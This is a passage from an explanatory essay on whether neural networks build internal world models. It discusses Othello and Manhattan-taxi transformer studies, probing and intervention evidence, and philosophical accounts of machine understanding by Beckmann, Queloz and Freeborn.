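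Both groups also changed the network's activations to switch a disc from one side to the other, without changing the list of moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the change to the activations, the predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors. Nanda and colleagues' method, which only adds a fixed pattern to the activations, reduced this to 0.1. Li's group found that changing the activations worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. A table of past games would not have helped with these boards, because it could not contain them.

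Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the original result was probably not specific to one network. The result also supports Keller and Eisenmann's reply to people who think a simple training goal can produce only memorised patterns, because the goal here was to predict the next move, without any reference to a board.

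But the network doesn't rely only on the board. From about halfway through a game, it often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that it uses the board less reliably towards the end, when shortcuts become easier. But altering the board in 1,000 late positions still changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as before, so the network seems more likely to use the board and a shortcut together.

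### A taxi network with an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual tests are too easy. They imagined a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random would contain no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves would be legal, because columns are rarely full.

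Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from the shortest routes between places, and another from random walks. Almost all the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

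The researchers' own test uses pairs of rides that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. The taxi has the same options from there in both cases, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10, where 1 is a perfect score.

When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they got streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Random errors would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

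Adding a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn also cut the shortest-route network's share of valid rides from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network coped much better, with 74% of its rides valid even when the chance was 75%. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Perhaps championship games and shortest routes include too few unusual positions for a network to learn the whole structure of the game or the street map.

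### Finding the map

For two years the taxi study was a standard example of good performance without a coherent model. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map.

They averaged the network's activations at each intersection and located the taxi on new rides by finding the closest average. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Then, on rides one turn from the destination, they replaced the activation pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for another, from which the taxi would have to turn a different way. In 93% of 200 cases, the network output the right turn for the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

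They also found what they call a compass, a pattern that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still chose legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The strange streets seem to come from errors in how the network tracks its location. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers at each layer, so the patterns overlap, which is called superposition. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger, and the network may produce a turn that is legal only there. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. But the signal became much weaker when a ride had already lasted 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4%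 in a test like the one that produced the impossible map.

As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on Vafa's test of paired rides rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their diagnosis, but 0.69 is well short of 1, and they had to tell the network where it was.

They also found evidence of a good map only in the random-walk network. In the network trained on shortest routes, the same method reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections, although that network also had a compass. It navigated best despite its poor map, so Vafa's suspicion of good scores looks right in its case.

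Part of the disagreement about the random-walk network is over definitions. Vafa and colleagues say that a network has recovered the map if the routes it can produce are exactly the valid ones, so a map that it can't use reliably doesn't count. Beckmann and colleagues distinguish having a map from finding one's place on it. A tourist with a good map who mistakes one corner for another will also describe some impossible routes, but she needs help finding her location more than she needs a new map.

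### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means seeing connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

In conceptual understanding, a model connects the many appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature (a direction in the model's activations) in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was the subject. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

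A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. By intervening on language models, researchers have traced the recall of such facts to particular layers. Facts may change while a model is running, and the main evidence that a network can track these changes comes from one trained on Othello moves, which represents the current state of the board internally.

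Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them. The evidence is the network that grokked addition modulo 113, which went from memorising answers to calculating them by representing numbers as points on circles. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a simpler mechanism, which they consider a step towards this kind of understanding. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, one part of a model marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael", and another part finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely to come next. The mechanism works equally well for sequences of random tokens, so it can't depend on having memorised the name.

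The evidence for the higher tiers comes from models less like those in everyday use. The bridge feature was found in a commercial language model, while the Othello and addition networks were tiny by comparison and each did only one thing. Researchers have since found similar procedures in large models, including one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to detect that it is nearing the end of a line of text. But no single study shows all three tiers for the same subject in one model.

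### Many mechanisms at once

Even when researchers find an impressive mechanism in a model, it is rarely the only one the model uses. When Claude 3.5 was asked for 36 + 59, it ran several calculations in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92, others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text and rough shortcuts to general procedures.

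A bad mechanism can therefore override a good one. In some models, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of an argument correctly. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms responded to how believable the statements were. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even success over a wide range of cases does not show which mechanism produced it, and so we have less reason to trust the model.

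People use shortcuts too. Someone adding 36 and 59 might notice that the answer is a bit under 100 and must end in 5. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. People at their best can do this, but plenty of students reject valid arguments that have silly conclusions. A model's mix of methods seems less worrying than its lack of a reliable way to choose between them.

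### Freeborn's conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a definition that could apply to people and machines alike. A system understands some property of a target to the extent that:

- it contains an adequate internal model, which captures real regularities in the target instead of memorising cases
- stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target
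- it can use the model to make reliable predictions about the property.

EQUATION meets these conditions for steel balls. Its formula is the model, the convention that t stands for seconds and d for metres provides the links, and its predictions are good. LOOK-UP fails the first condition, because its table has to grow with every fall it covers.

Freeborn insists that the links must be fixed in advance and run automatically as part of the system. Otherwise, a researcher could interpret the activations afterwards and supply the understanding herself. An Othello probe is therefore evidence about the network but not part of what the network understands.

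Freeborn doesn't apply this rule consistently. In one of his examples, a network learns to give a number for any point in space, and the points where the number is zero form the surface of a ring doughnut. The surface has one hole, and Freeborn concludes that the network understands this property, although the training data included no mention of holes. But a separate program has to draw the surface before anyone can count the holes. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network has learned the right shape but predicts nothing about holes.

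His broader claim, the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, is that deep learning systems often understand their targets, but in a fragmented way. They tend to learn many rules that each work in some area, using variables that people find unnatural, whereas a scientist would want a few principles that cover everything. Gary Marcus, for example, trained a small network on even numbers to repeat whatever number it was given. It succeeded with other even numbers nearby but failed with odd ones.

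Freeborn attributes this to how networks learn. Training rewards low error on the examples, and a flexible network can achieve that by combining many partial solutions instead of learning a general principle. He illustrates the difference with some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One system fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky but did not recover its orbit. Another estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, as 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093, but only because Freeborn had built Kepler's ellipse into the system.

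The hypothesis fits the taxi and arithmetic results well. But it is rather hard to refute, because Freeborn can count every patchwork in its favour and treat the addition network, which learned a single procedure, as an exception. Testing it properly would require a measure of how fractured a network is and a fair sample of networks.

### Could the evidence mislead?

The list of moves determines the Othello board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle learn the rules and work out the board itself from a network that had merely stored the moves. The probes on untrained networks are some evidence against this, because those networks also retain some information about the moves, yet the probes did badly. Linear probes are stronger evidence, since they are too simple to compute which discs have changed colour. A probe's failure can also mislead. Before anyone thought to label discs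 "mine" and "yours", the poor results from linear probes wrongly suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board.

A network may also not use the structure that a probe finds in it. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections very accurately from the taxi network, but they did not show that the network uses them. They also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues in which language models formed representations from their prompts and then sometimes failed to use them. Interventions can test whether a network uses a representation, but they can also push the network into states that it would never reach by itself. It therefore matters that the patterns of random intersections had so little effect on the taxi.

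A deeper objection is that nobody has settled which structure would be enough. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the Othello network to a climate model. A program that simulates the weather contains jet streams, in the sense that an expert could find them in its numbers, but few people would say that it understands jet streams. They give three replies:

- The board is readable by linear probes, so the network has organized it in a simple form.
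- The patterns for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly reproducing the layout of the board.
- Changing the board changes the moves.

The reply about layout is the weakest. Li's group found a fainter, more jumbled version of the layout even when they trained probes on numbers that a random formula, rather than the network, had produced from Othello moves. Nobody has shown that the network uses the layout either. The reply about changing the board is much stronger, because the interventions show that the network uses the board. But moving a jet stream in a climate model would change its forecast too, so the sceptic can still question whether using the board amounts to understanding.

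Someone who accepts Freeborn's conditions could consistently agree that the climate model understands jet streams a little, and Freeborn describes his account as deliberately thin. Searle would object that every structure discussed here is still part of a program. No probe could settle that dispute, but researchers can at least say which structure they would count as understanding before they look inside the model.

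### Memory, procedure or model?

Internal evidence can separate memorised answers from a general procedure quite well in small networks. The addition network did not depend on its circles early in training, but needed them by the end. A similar but less precise separation is possible in language models. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. According to Beckmann and Queloz, this suppressed word-for-word recitation and damaged the models' ability to answer questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text.

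It is harder to distinguish a practised procedure from a general model, because both work on new cases. One way is to change a single thing inside the system and see how far the effects spread:

| What the system has | Expected effect of a change inside it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised answer | One answer changes and the rest stay the same | A row in LOOK-UP's table |
| A practised procedure | Every answer that uses the procedure changes, usually in the same way | The borrowing rule in Soar |
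| A general model | Whatever depends on the changed part changes to fit it | A disc on the Othello network's board |

By this standard, the random-walk taxi network has a model of Manhattan, since moving the taxi changed the network's turn to suit the new position. The shortest-route network, with its compass and poor map, looks more like a driver who has learned to keep heading roughly the right way. But the difference is partly one of degree. The circles that add numbers modulo 113, for example, work for every pair of numbers, but they are specific to 113 and would give wrong answers modulo 97.

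In all these cases, the researchers knew exactly what a correct model would contain. They could check 64 squares against the rules of Othello and thousands of intersections against a street map. Nobody fully understands heart disease, so a researcher who found a model of it inside a medical system could check only the parts that doctors already know.
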